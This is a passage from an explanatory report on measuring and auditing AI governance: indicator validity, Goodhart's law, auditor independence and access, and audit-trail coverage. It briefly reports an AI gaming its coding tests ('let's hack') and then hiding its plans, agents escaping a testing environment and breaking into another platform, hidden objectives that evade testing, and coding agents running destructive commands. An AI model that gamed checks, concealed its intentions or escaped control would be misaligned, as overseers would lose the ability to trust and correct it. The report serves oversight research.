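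Stronger correlations would not have helped much, because the outside signal is itself text from policy documents, and Meng sorted it using the same keywords for the ten requirements. Even a correlation of 0.9 would have shown only that policy documents tend to discuss similar subjects, not that children are safer where the GapScore is low. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same problem in criminal justice, where two risk scores based on arrests will probably agree, giving a false sense of security about both.

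It is also unclear which result would have counted against Graph-GAP. GapScore and the readiness score both correlate positively with the signal, even though a high GapScore is bad and a high readiness score is good. Meng describes another comparison, with 32 documents from regulators and other authorities, including the notice of a fine that Britain's data protection regulator imposed on TikTok. This is closer to real events but is still a comparison of wording. Meng proposes a later test against rates of incidents or penalties, which would be much better evidence.

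Meng also tested how much the ranking of the ten requirements depends on the equal weights, by replacing them with 5,000 random sets. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten requirements make 45 pairs. The average tau was 0.559, so about 35 pairs kept their order and 10 reversed it. At the 5th percentile tau was 0.289, and 16 pairs reversed. Meng describes this as moderate stability or better. The rankings move so much because nine of the ten scores lie between 4.15 and 4.50. Transparency has the largest gap under equal weights but is tied for sixth if only the mechanism dimension counts. Child safety comes out best under almost any weights, but the order of the other nine depends heavily on the choice of weights, which nobody has justified.

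Finally, Meng sorts the requirements into three priority groups using cut-offs for the two scores. By the paper's own figures, eight of the ten are in the wrong group. Empowerment and skills, for example, has the second-largest gap at 4.46, but Meng puts it in a "steady-state maintenance" group for gaps below 3.00, even though no requirement scored below 3.00. A government that followed this table would give low priority to one of the largest gaps the method found.

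### How common the problem is

Reviews of governance tools suggest that weak validation is widespread, not limited to Graph-GAP. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the research group World Privacy Forum, examined in detail 18 tools from governments and international organisations, ranging from questionnaires to software. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that Kaye and Dixon considered unsuitable for the purpose. Two of these measures were SHAP and LIME, the explanation tools that Pathak's score compares. Both can give misleading accounts of complex models. The third was the "four-fifths rule", a test for discrimination in hiring that designers have applied well outside US employment law.

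The 39% figure shows that official bodies were passing on contested measures, often without a warning, when the research ended in October 2023. Some of the tools have probably changed since. The figure doesn't show that 39% of governance tools give wrong answers, because a tool counted even if it only mentioned such a measure. The seven include a Singaporean method whose supporting document warns that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. They also include the OECD's whole catalogue of tools, which counts as one tool although 15 of its entries feature such measures. Singapore's AI Verify goes further than a mention, with a component that runs SHAP.

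In a later review of 226 tools, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked their usability or effectiveness, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* and found that evaluations mostly tested whether tools were easy to use, with much less attention to whether they changed how developers build AI. A bank's staff could find a checklist clear and quick to complete and still make the same decisions as before.

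*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 academic papers. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, leaving few for the other seven principles, which include responsibility and dignity. Of the 167 transparency measures, only about a third assessed how users interact with the output. This is a problem of content validity, because explainability depends on the audience. Many measures also lacked guidance on what score should lead someone to change or withdraw a system.

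Researchers who work on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, have reached a similar judgment about their own tests. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities that Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song and six other researchers drafted and more than 100 conference participants discussed. It describes existing benchmarks and audits as often weak in construct validity, in internal validity (whether a test measures a real ability or only skill at the test itself) and in external validity (whether the results hold in real use). This is expert opinion, not a count of flawed tests, and credit scoring may be easier to measure than the deceptive tendencies that the document covers. Still, many of the people who agreed on it design such tests or work for the companies that have to pass them.

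### What happens when the measure becomes a target

A valid indicator can stop being valid once people have a reason to raise it. Suppose that among uninspected banks, those with complete records also tend to make fewer mistakes, because careful staff do both. An auditor could then use record completeness to estimate which banks make fewer mistakes. But if a regulator fines any bank whose records are less than 95% complete, the cheapest way to comply may be to pay a contractor to fill in the blanks at the end of each month. Every bank could reach 95% this way without making fewer mistakes. Economists and auditors call this effect Goodhart's law.

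The four-fifths rule is an example of an official check turning into a target. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, if an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of discrimination. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference may also be discriminatory, and a larger one may not be. In June 2023 the chair of the agency that enforces employment discrimination law called the rule a check and only one of the standards used at the start of an investigation.

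Software designers kept the 80% threshold but left out most of its qualifications. Kaye and Dixon found the threshold in several widely used fairness tools, including one with an algorithm called the Disparate Impact Remover. They also cite a 2019 study of 18 companies selling automated tests for job applicants. Three explicitly mentioned the 80% rule, and several claimed to test their models for bias and fix any they found.

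Suppose a hiring system accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. The vendor could find and fix what is lowering women's acceptance rate, so that the system accepts 40 of them and the ratio rises to 0.80. It could also raise the ratio to 0.81 by rejecting 13 more men, which wouldn't help any women. Kaye and Dixon document how the check became a design target, but they don't report a vendor gaming the ratio this way.

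The *Singapore Consensus* describes an AI system that found and exploited weaknesses in how its developer scored its programming work. It wrote "let's hack" and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. A company that faces penalties has a similar temptation to game an audit, and an auditor who adds a second indicator to catch manipulation of the first may find that the company has learned to satisfy both.

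### When an imperfect measure is better than none

Supporters of indicators reply, with good reason, that people can revise a bad measure but cannot check a principle that has no measure. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ethical principles need numbers, or at least ranked grades, before anyone can enforce them, and that without robust measures oversight is "haphazard at best". Perrier also thinks current AI evaluation makes little use of measurement theory, and wants better measures rather than fewer.

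The second half of the reply goes too far, because people can check an unmeasured principle case by case. A judge can decide whether the bank treated one applicant fairly without scoring anything, and an inspector can read fifty files and write a critical report. But regulators do need measures to compare 300 banks or tell a bank in advance what it must achieve, so an unmeasured principle is hard to enforce consistently.

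People will revise a bad measure only if they can first discover that it is bad. Publishing the formula is enough to expose arithmetic mistakes like those in the Contestability Assessment Score, but not the problem with the bank's sign-off rate, because that rate is calculated correctly. To expose that problem, someone has to collect evidence that doesn't come from the indicator, by planting mistakes or re-examining refused loans, and be willing to publish an embarrassing result.

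The correction also has to reach everyone who uses the measure. The four-fifths rule came with qualifications from the beginning, and the head of the responsible agency was still repeating them 45 years later, but they had little effect on software that already had the 80% threshold hard-coded.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on an AI system's output should have to write a "Validity Case" stating exactly what it claims based on that output, the evidence for the claim and the limits within which it holds. If the evidence fails, the institution would have to narrow the permitted use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it has already made. They build on existing rules such as Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to address their assumptions about what their data measure. That article covers the data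 behind the bank's scoring system, not the indicators an auditor uses to judge the bank, but the proposed procedure would work for both.

For the sign-off rate, the bank would have to replace "our decisions have human oversight" with "an officer signed every refusal", unless it could show that officers catch mistakes. The narrower claim is true, and a regulator could still use the rate to find a branch that skips the signature. The reply holds when an indicator is used this way, as an easy check for obvious failures that leads to a closer look. It is much weaker when people stop investigating after a good score, because then nobody collects the evidence that would show the measure needs revising.

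## The independence view: only outside checks with real access count as verification

Suppose the bank does test its loan officers with planted mistakes, and announces that they caught 95%. The refused applicant has only the bank's word for this. She doesn't know whether the mistakes were hard to spot, or whether the bank ran the test several times and reported the best result. On the independence view, the 95% is only a claim until someone with no stake in the result can repeat the test and is free to report a different number.

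This matters even if the bank is honest, because a dishonest bank could publish the same figure and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They argue that publishing more wouldn't be enough, because much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so independent experts have to examine it and report what they find. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits.

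Independence depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, who chooses the tests and samples, and what the auditor may see. A company can grant independence on one of these and not the others. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers acting for the evaluation organisation METR then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, conducting the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from their report.

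### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Companies often pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. They point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for contracts led to rubber-stamping. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. AI auditors may find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few leading AI companies.

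Alternatives include payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But that incentive helps only with harms that lead to insurance claims, and a woman who never learns that her bank recorded her income incorrectly won't file a claim.

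An evaluator that takes no money from the company may still not be independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's centre for AI standards, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some private evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced systems at dedicated organisations, so a rule that excluded everyone with a connection to the industry, a government or a cause might leave nobody to do the work. Public disclosure of those connections is a more realistic minimum.

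### Who chooses the tests and the sample

Suppose a lender makes 50,000 automated decisions a day. An auditor draws 300 records at random and looks for failures, such as a wrong income figure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures at all is:

(1 − p)^300

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, and it is smaller at higher rates. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

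That is a real result but not very reassuring, because 1% of 50,000 daily decisions is 500 failures a day. To lower the limit to 50 a day, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 records without finding a failure.

If the company picks the 300 records, a clean sample puts no limit on how many of the other 49,700 decisions could be faulty. If 10% of its decisions were faulty, or 5,000 a day, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about once in 50 trillion attempts, but the company could easily find 300 sound records among the other 45,000. It might do this unintentionally, by sending the files that are easiest to retrieve.

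A random draw requires a complete list of decisions, since it can't include any that the system never logged. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor can spot only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 1,000 a day. A better view of the system can help the auditor recognise more failures, which can lower the limit as much as a bigger sample would.

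Control matters for tests as well as records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and pass marks instead of confirming the company's, and to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. The company shouldn't see the test questions, because it could train its system on them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors record their questions and criteria before they see any results. This restrains the auditor too, because an outsider who runs enough tests can usually find one that makes a company look bad.

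### What the auditor may see

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a finer scale of access than the three levels described earlier, based on work by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Applied to the loan, it looks like this:

| Access level | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could do at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs only | Submit invented applications and compare the answers |
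| Outside-the-box | Documents as well as outputs | Read test reports and a summary of the training data |
| Grey-box | Some internals, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Inspect the model's intermediate calculations for one application |
| White-box | The full model, its training data and the training process | Retrain the model without a suspect input |
| State-embedded | A state body's legal powers | Compel the bank to hand over what it would rather keep |

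The last level differs in kind from the others, since it describes who does the checking and with what authority.

How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to audit models, varying the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the larger auditing networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so the best way to measure it is to look at more outputs.

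In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. The bank could do the same by answering an auditor's invented application with the result for a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks that saw only the model's yes or no stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Seeing the raw score and all the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69. The models were tiny, with five inputs and synthetic data, and the networks judged each answer separately. A human auditor could compare many answers and look for contradictions, but a single yes or no doesn't show which application it belongs to.

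Access to internals also has limits. Among networks trained to detect lies by large language models, those with the most data and the deepest access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. An auditor who relied on the first figure would be badly overconfident about detecting new types of lie.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference, on this scale, between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers can routinely get. They code a rule green if there is no gap, amber if verifiers could close the gap with deeper access under contracts and in secure facilities, and red if they would need access that nobody currently provides at scale.

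They coded 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines and AI companies' own safety frameworks. In their table, sixteen are amber, three are red, one (Singapore's framework and its AI Verify tests) is a mix of green and amber, and a UN resolution has no code. The red entries are Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the AI Act, treated as one instrument; California's SB 53, on the most advanced AI; and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. The text mentions four red entries, but it seems to count the vetoed bill twice.

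These totals are rough at best. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. The colours also don't always follow the definition. For eight of the amber instruments, the table lists only behavioural access, which outside evaluators already have, so there should be no gap. The explanation for SB 53 suggests why. The law accepts developers' own reports, but Seth and Sankarapu code it red because outputs and documents can't show that a model has no hidden objectives. They seem to have compared the access verifiers have with the access that the underlying *claim* would require. That comparison is more useful, but its result depends on what claim a reader finds in each law.

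They also concede that the gap may be partly deliberate. Regulators in many fields ask for documented procedures because nobody could verify the outcome.

The notion of fragile assurance is more solid than the count. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence wouldn't support the claim even when reproduced. A fragile claim may still be true. The bank's 95% figure for planted mistakes is fragile for the first reason until an outsider repeats the test. Its 100% sign-off rate is fragile for the second reason, and would remain so however many outsiders recounted the signatures, because independent checking can't make an invalid indicator valid.

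Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so testing outputs further may not tell the two apart. But Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness, and for showing that a system has some capability.

This concession covers much of what a regulator would want to know about credit scoring. An auditor who can submit 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex doesn't need the model's internals to find out whether the answers differ. But the auditor has to know that the answers are genuine, as the experiment with swapped inputs shows, and that they come from the model the bank uses on real customers. The auditor could check by comparing the answers with decisions the bank has already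 sent out.

Both researchers recommend that evaluators add evidence from models' internal workings to their reports. They work for a company, Lexsi Labs, that may have a commercial interest in this advice. But they also warn that the methods are immature and could become another source of fragile assurance.

### The price of confidence, and the case for internal audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of leading AI developers. Their cost estimates are, as they say, very uncertain:

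| Level | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Some internals, company records and staff interviews, for months | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
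| 3 | All models and decisions, over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered the other two levels not yet feasible. Even at level 2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An audit of one credit model would presumably be much cheaper, but a small lender might still struggle to pay for it.

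An internal audit costs less and can start earlier. The bank's own team can question the choice of training data before anyone builds the model. An outsider who arrives after release may find a fault that has already affected thousands of people, and Verma and colleagues warn that external audits at that stage can delay repairs while the harm spreads. Internal teams also have the deepest technical access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), although outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

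Giving auditors deeper access also exposes more of a company's secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and work out characteristics of a model. Other industries manage this risk with confidentiality agreements and isolated rooms or computer systems where auditors can examine sensitive material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a secure computing environment of this kind for AI, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

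These are all good reasons to have internal auditors, but they don't give an outsider reason to believe the results, which companies rarely share anyway. The internal team could sensibly do most of the testing, with an outsider repeating a random sample of it. If the bank has run 200 tests and an auditor reruns 20 chosen at random and gets matching results on all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 26 of the 200 were wrong. That limit is loose, but the auditor only has to do a tenth of the work.

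### A third-party framework and its first trials

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to turn outside assessment into a standard procedure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* provides a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people affected, a grading table and a template for the final report. The grading table covers each stage from the original idea to monitoring after release, and has separate grades for the process and its outcome. A team could get a good grade for consulting staff about how a new tool would fit into their work and still get a bad grade for the outcome because the tool doesn't fit.

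The whole system then gets one of four grades:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest grade is the cleverest part of the design. A company that withholds its logs receives that grade, so a reader can't mistake the refusal for a clean report. Many scoring schemes would just leave some boxes empty.

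The research team tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already stopped using. They interviewed seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, but none of the seven were seeking housing. The interviews revealed problems with both tools. The document tool came out of pressure from management to do something with AI, and one of its designers described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool couldn't get concrete information about its effects on people.

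Six experts also assessed the framework in interviews after a ten-minute presentation. They were mostly positive about its coverage and ease of use. But one couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

The trials give little evidence of whether the framework works as an independent check. Its designers applied it themselves, and they collected no data on outcomes, such as the models' performance, so they didn't test half of the grading table. A strict assessor with so little evidence might have had to give both systems the lowest grade. The designers also define "third-party" loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include the bank's own risk department. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and want longer studies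 that compare teams with and without the framework. Their funders included NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

### Who acts on the findings

A fully independent audit can still change nothing. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that others must understand and use, but don't ensure accountability. If an auditor finds that the bank recorded the wrong income for 400 applicants, someone with authority over the bank still has to make it reopen their cases.

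That person also has to see the finding. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published the following month, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A company may have good reasons to remove a technical detail from a report, but if it can also remove the conclusion, it decides whether a regulator learns of the problem. To guard against this in their own proposed trials, Seth and Sankarapu suggest that the verifier publish the thresholds,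 the record of the attempt and a verdict, even if the verifier cannot reproduce the company's result.

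## Traceability: does a complete record show how a decision was made?

Suppose the bank reports that 94% of its refusals are traceable. This may mean only that its log has an entry for each of those refusals, or it may mean that an outsider could use the entries to reconstruct which data, model and people produced each one. A customer might even take it to mean that the entries show why each refusal was justified. These claims need different evidence, and a count of log entries supports only the first.

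### What goes into the record

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) set out what to log, from choosing training data to handling incidents after release. They want human decisions recorded in the same sequence as technical events, so that an auditor can see who approved a new model version and whether anyone waived a check.

Suppose the bank also uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, to collect applicants' documents. A full record of one refusal would then contain:

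| Link | What the bank would record |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Where the model's training data came from, and what staff changed in it |
| Model version | The version running that day, its settings and the cut-off |
| Inputs | The income figure and the document it came from |
| Tool calls | The agent's request to a payroll database, and the reply |
| Human actions | The officer who confirmed the result, and when |
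| Output | The score and the letter |

The bank can record the data lineage once for each model version. The other five links are recorded for each decision, and shared identifiers connect them. If every entry includes the application number and every model has its own code, an auditor can find all the records for one refusal or for one model in March.

A hash chain protects entries against later changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data change. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

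hash of entry 40 = H(entry 40, hash of entry 39)

If someone later changes the income in entry 40, the entry's hash will no longer match, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will notice. A person who controls the whole log could also recalculate every later hash, so someone outside the bank should hold a copy of a recent hash. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade this protection on four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures that a third party can verify.

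### How to compute coverage

Nian and colleagues also define several measures of how complete a record is. The basic one is:

action coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ relevant actions that took place

Two separate measures of traceability are how many of the required fields an auditor can recover for each recorded action, and the share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. A log might show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the reply. Such an entry counts towards coverage but is of little use to an investigator. A single missing field can also make it impossible to check whether a rule was followed. If the log has no field for who approved a refusal, an auditor can't tell whether anyone did, even with ten million entries.

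Scores for separate links can make the whole chain look better than it is. Suppose the bank keeps each of the five links for 98% of decisions, and failures are independent. The share of decisions with all five is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

About 90% of decisions are therefore fully traceable, even though each of the five links is recorded for 98% of them. For the lender with 50,000 decisions a day, about 4,800 a day would have a link missing. The traceable share depends on how failures overlap. It would be 98% if one faulty server lost all five links for the same 2% of decisions, and exactly 90% if no two failures affected the same decision. Longer chains are complete less often, so an agent that makes 30 tool calls, each logged 98% of the time, leaves a complete trail in only about 55% of its runs.

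An auditor should therefore ask for the share of decisions that have every link, not the average across links. But calculating that share requires the total number of decisions or actions, which an incomplete log can't supply.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for AI agents in *Hearsay*. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes the agent's requests to tools and also writes the log. In all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, the harness was the only writer of the log. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it keep false records, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The records from all 28 runs passed the hash chain's verification.

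They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record showed whether it was one of the 33.

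Reading the records carefully helped only a little. One AI model flagged 49% of the records that the researchers had altered and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, voting by majority, caught 37% of the altered records. But when the researchers kept their own ledger of messages outside the harness and compared it with each record, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

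Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply the same idea to an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, a server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each keep a separate log. For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves a claim that every email with an attachment had a recorded permission. In another case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

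A claim of 100% coverage is much harder to prove than to disprove. If the firm writes all the records, an auditor can never rule out an unlogged email that broke the policy, because the records would look the same with or without it. Zhao and colleagues prove this formally. A bank therefore can't establish 100% coverage from its own log, however well it protects the log.

An auditor with several incomplete logs can estimate how many entries are missing from all of them, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one log has 90 emails, another has 80, and 72 appear in both, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. The logs together contain 98, so about two are missing from both. This works only if the logs lose entries independently. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a method of this kind on a purpose-built system that loses records. With two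 activity logs and a record of the final state, the estimated range contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the two activity logs alone, it did so in 10.

### From a record to a reconstruction

A robot study shows how easily a measure of what a log contains can be mistaken for a measure of how well someone can reconstruct a decision from it. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents a system in which a warehouse robot logs what its sensors detected, the action it took, the alternatives and the reason. In one example, the robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the log adds that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

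Temel ran 500 simulated decision cycles, 100 in each of five scenarios. On average, the log linked 98.6% of the factors behind a decision to a sensor reading (evidence traceability). The record had no gaps for 99.0% of the period (temporal continuity). For 98.1% of decisions, the log contained the action, the alternatives and the reason (decision reconstructability).

The 98.1% score conflicts with the rest of the paper. Temel writes that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which gives a score of 95.4% (477 ÷ 500). A score of 98.1% would mean only nine or ten incomplete records. The 98.1% is the average of the scores for the five scenarios, but some of those scores are impossible. Each scenario has 100 decisions that either pass or fail, so its score must be a whole percentage, yet the scores include 96.6% and 98.2%.

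The 95.4% figure is probably the right one, because it is close to the rate Temel programmed. The simulation cuts off the reason in 2% of cases and fails to generate alternatives in 2.5%, which leaves about 95.6% of records complete (0.98 × 0.975). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a real robot would lose records.

Temel's comparison with other methods is also weak. Temel estimated the scores of LIME, SHAP and a third method, attention, from their designs without running them. The three methods get 20–35% for evidence traceability, LIME and SHAP get 0% for continuity, and reconstructability is marked "N/A". LIME and SHAP estimate which inputs mattered for a single prediction. They were not designed to keep a log, so a zero for continuity reflects their purpose, not how well they work. An ordinary event recorder would have been a fairer comparison.

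Reconstructability is supposed to mean that an independent engineer could work out what happened and why. But the formula only checks that three items are in the log, so a robot that logged the same made-up reason every time would score 100%. No engineer took part in the evaluation, and Temel acknowledges that nobody has tested whether investigators find the records useful.

Storage limits could lower the real figure further. Temel estimates that full records from 100,000 robots would take up more than 30 petabytes in six months. He proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, then only summaries unless someone has flagged the decision. If a bank did this, most of the detail about an apparently routine refusal would be gone by the time the customer complained three weeks later.

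Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, starts from the objection that a log may exist and still not answer an auditor's question. Solozobov calls the mistake of assuming otherwise the "container fallacy". The model checks seven properties of each decision, including who acted, under which policy, on what inputs and with what result. By default, it scores them like this:

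completeness = (fully recovered + opaque + 0.5 × partly recovered) ÷ 7

Solozobov's method always classifies the model's reasoning as "opaque" and gives it full credit, as it does in all 140 invented scenarios. A seventh of every score is therefore for something that nobody reconstructed. Instead, the method describes what information the model had, what rules constrained it and what it could do. Solozobov argues that an auditor needs to know whether the agent stayed within its authority, not what happened inside the model. That is a reasonable limit for an audit of authority, and even a log of the model's stated reasoning would not show whether the model really worked that way.

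Solozobov also scored public reports of three real incidents, in which coding agents ran destructive commands. In each, two properties were fully recoverable, two partly, two not at all, and the reasoning was opaque:

(2 + 1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 7 = 57.1%

Without credit for the reasoning, the score would be 42.9%. Either way, the reports show what the agent did but not which policy allowed it, and the policy is what an investigator would most want to know.

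A more direct way to measure reconstruction is to have someone attempt it. Most of the scales described so far reward documentation. The Contestability Assessment Score, for instance, gives full marks for logs that are detailed, accessible and kept long enough, whether or not anybody has used them. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, grades research and teaching materials made with AI, and sets a different standard for the top grade:

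| Grade | Traceability |
|---|---|
| 0 | No usable record |
| 1 | Unsupported assertions about sources or checks |
| 2 | Some sources and checks, but an important step is unclear |
| 3 | Documentation from which someone could reconstruct the result |
| 4 | An independent reviewer has used the records to reconstruct the result |

A grade of 3 means internal validation, and a grade of 4 means external verification. Shintani doesn't require external verification for traceability, though. Traceability isn't among the four properties that must reach a minimum grade, and all five invented examples get a 3 for it. Nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would give the same grades.

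A bank could test its records by giving an outsider those for 50 randomly chosen refusals and asking them to identify the inputs, model version, cut-off and officer in each case. The outsider could then rerun the scoring model and compare the results with the letters sent to applicants. Rerunning a language model is less reliable. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs. A change to the software made all 1,000 outputs identical, but without such a control an auditor needs the original output because rerunning the prompt may not reproduce it.

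### Where one firm's records stop

Often no single firm has the whole record. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains in which separate firms may provide the computing power, data, model, adaptation services and final product. One firm's outputs may become another's training data, and different sources can lead to the same output, so an investigator often can't trace a result back to its origin. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that detailed local logs can still omit the interactions between components, and that nobody can faithfully recover evidence that a system didn't record at the time.

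Suppose the bank got the applicant's income from a data broker. The bank's log shows a request and a reply of €2,100. Only the broker's log could show whether the broker took that figure from a payslip or estimated it from her postcode. The bank could truthfully report 100% coverage of its own steps and still be unable to say where the mistake came from.

If the bank, the software company and the broker each keep complete records for 95% of decisions, and the gaps in their records are independent, an auditor with access to all three can follow about 86% of decisions from end to end. If the broker refuses access, the auditor can follow none of them from end to end. In Solozobov's scenarios, average completeness was 82.3% when agents stayed within one monitored system and 68.0% when they crossed into others. Solozobov built the expected loss of evidence into the scenarios, so these numbers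 illustrate the problem but don't measure its size.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that suppliers publish signed pointers. The broker would give the bank a signed reference to the broker's log entry, with a hash of the underlying file but not the file itself. If the broker later produced the file, an auditor could use the hash to check whether it had changed. This protects trade secrets and makes it hard for the broker to substitute a better file after a complaint. It doesn't oblige the broker to produce the file, so the bank would also need a contract that gives auditors access. The broker's original entry could also be false.

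### Whether the record shows why

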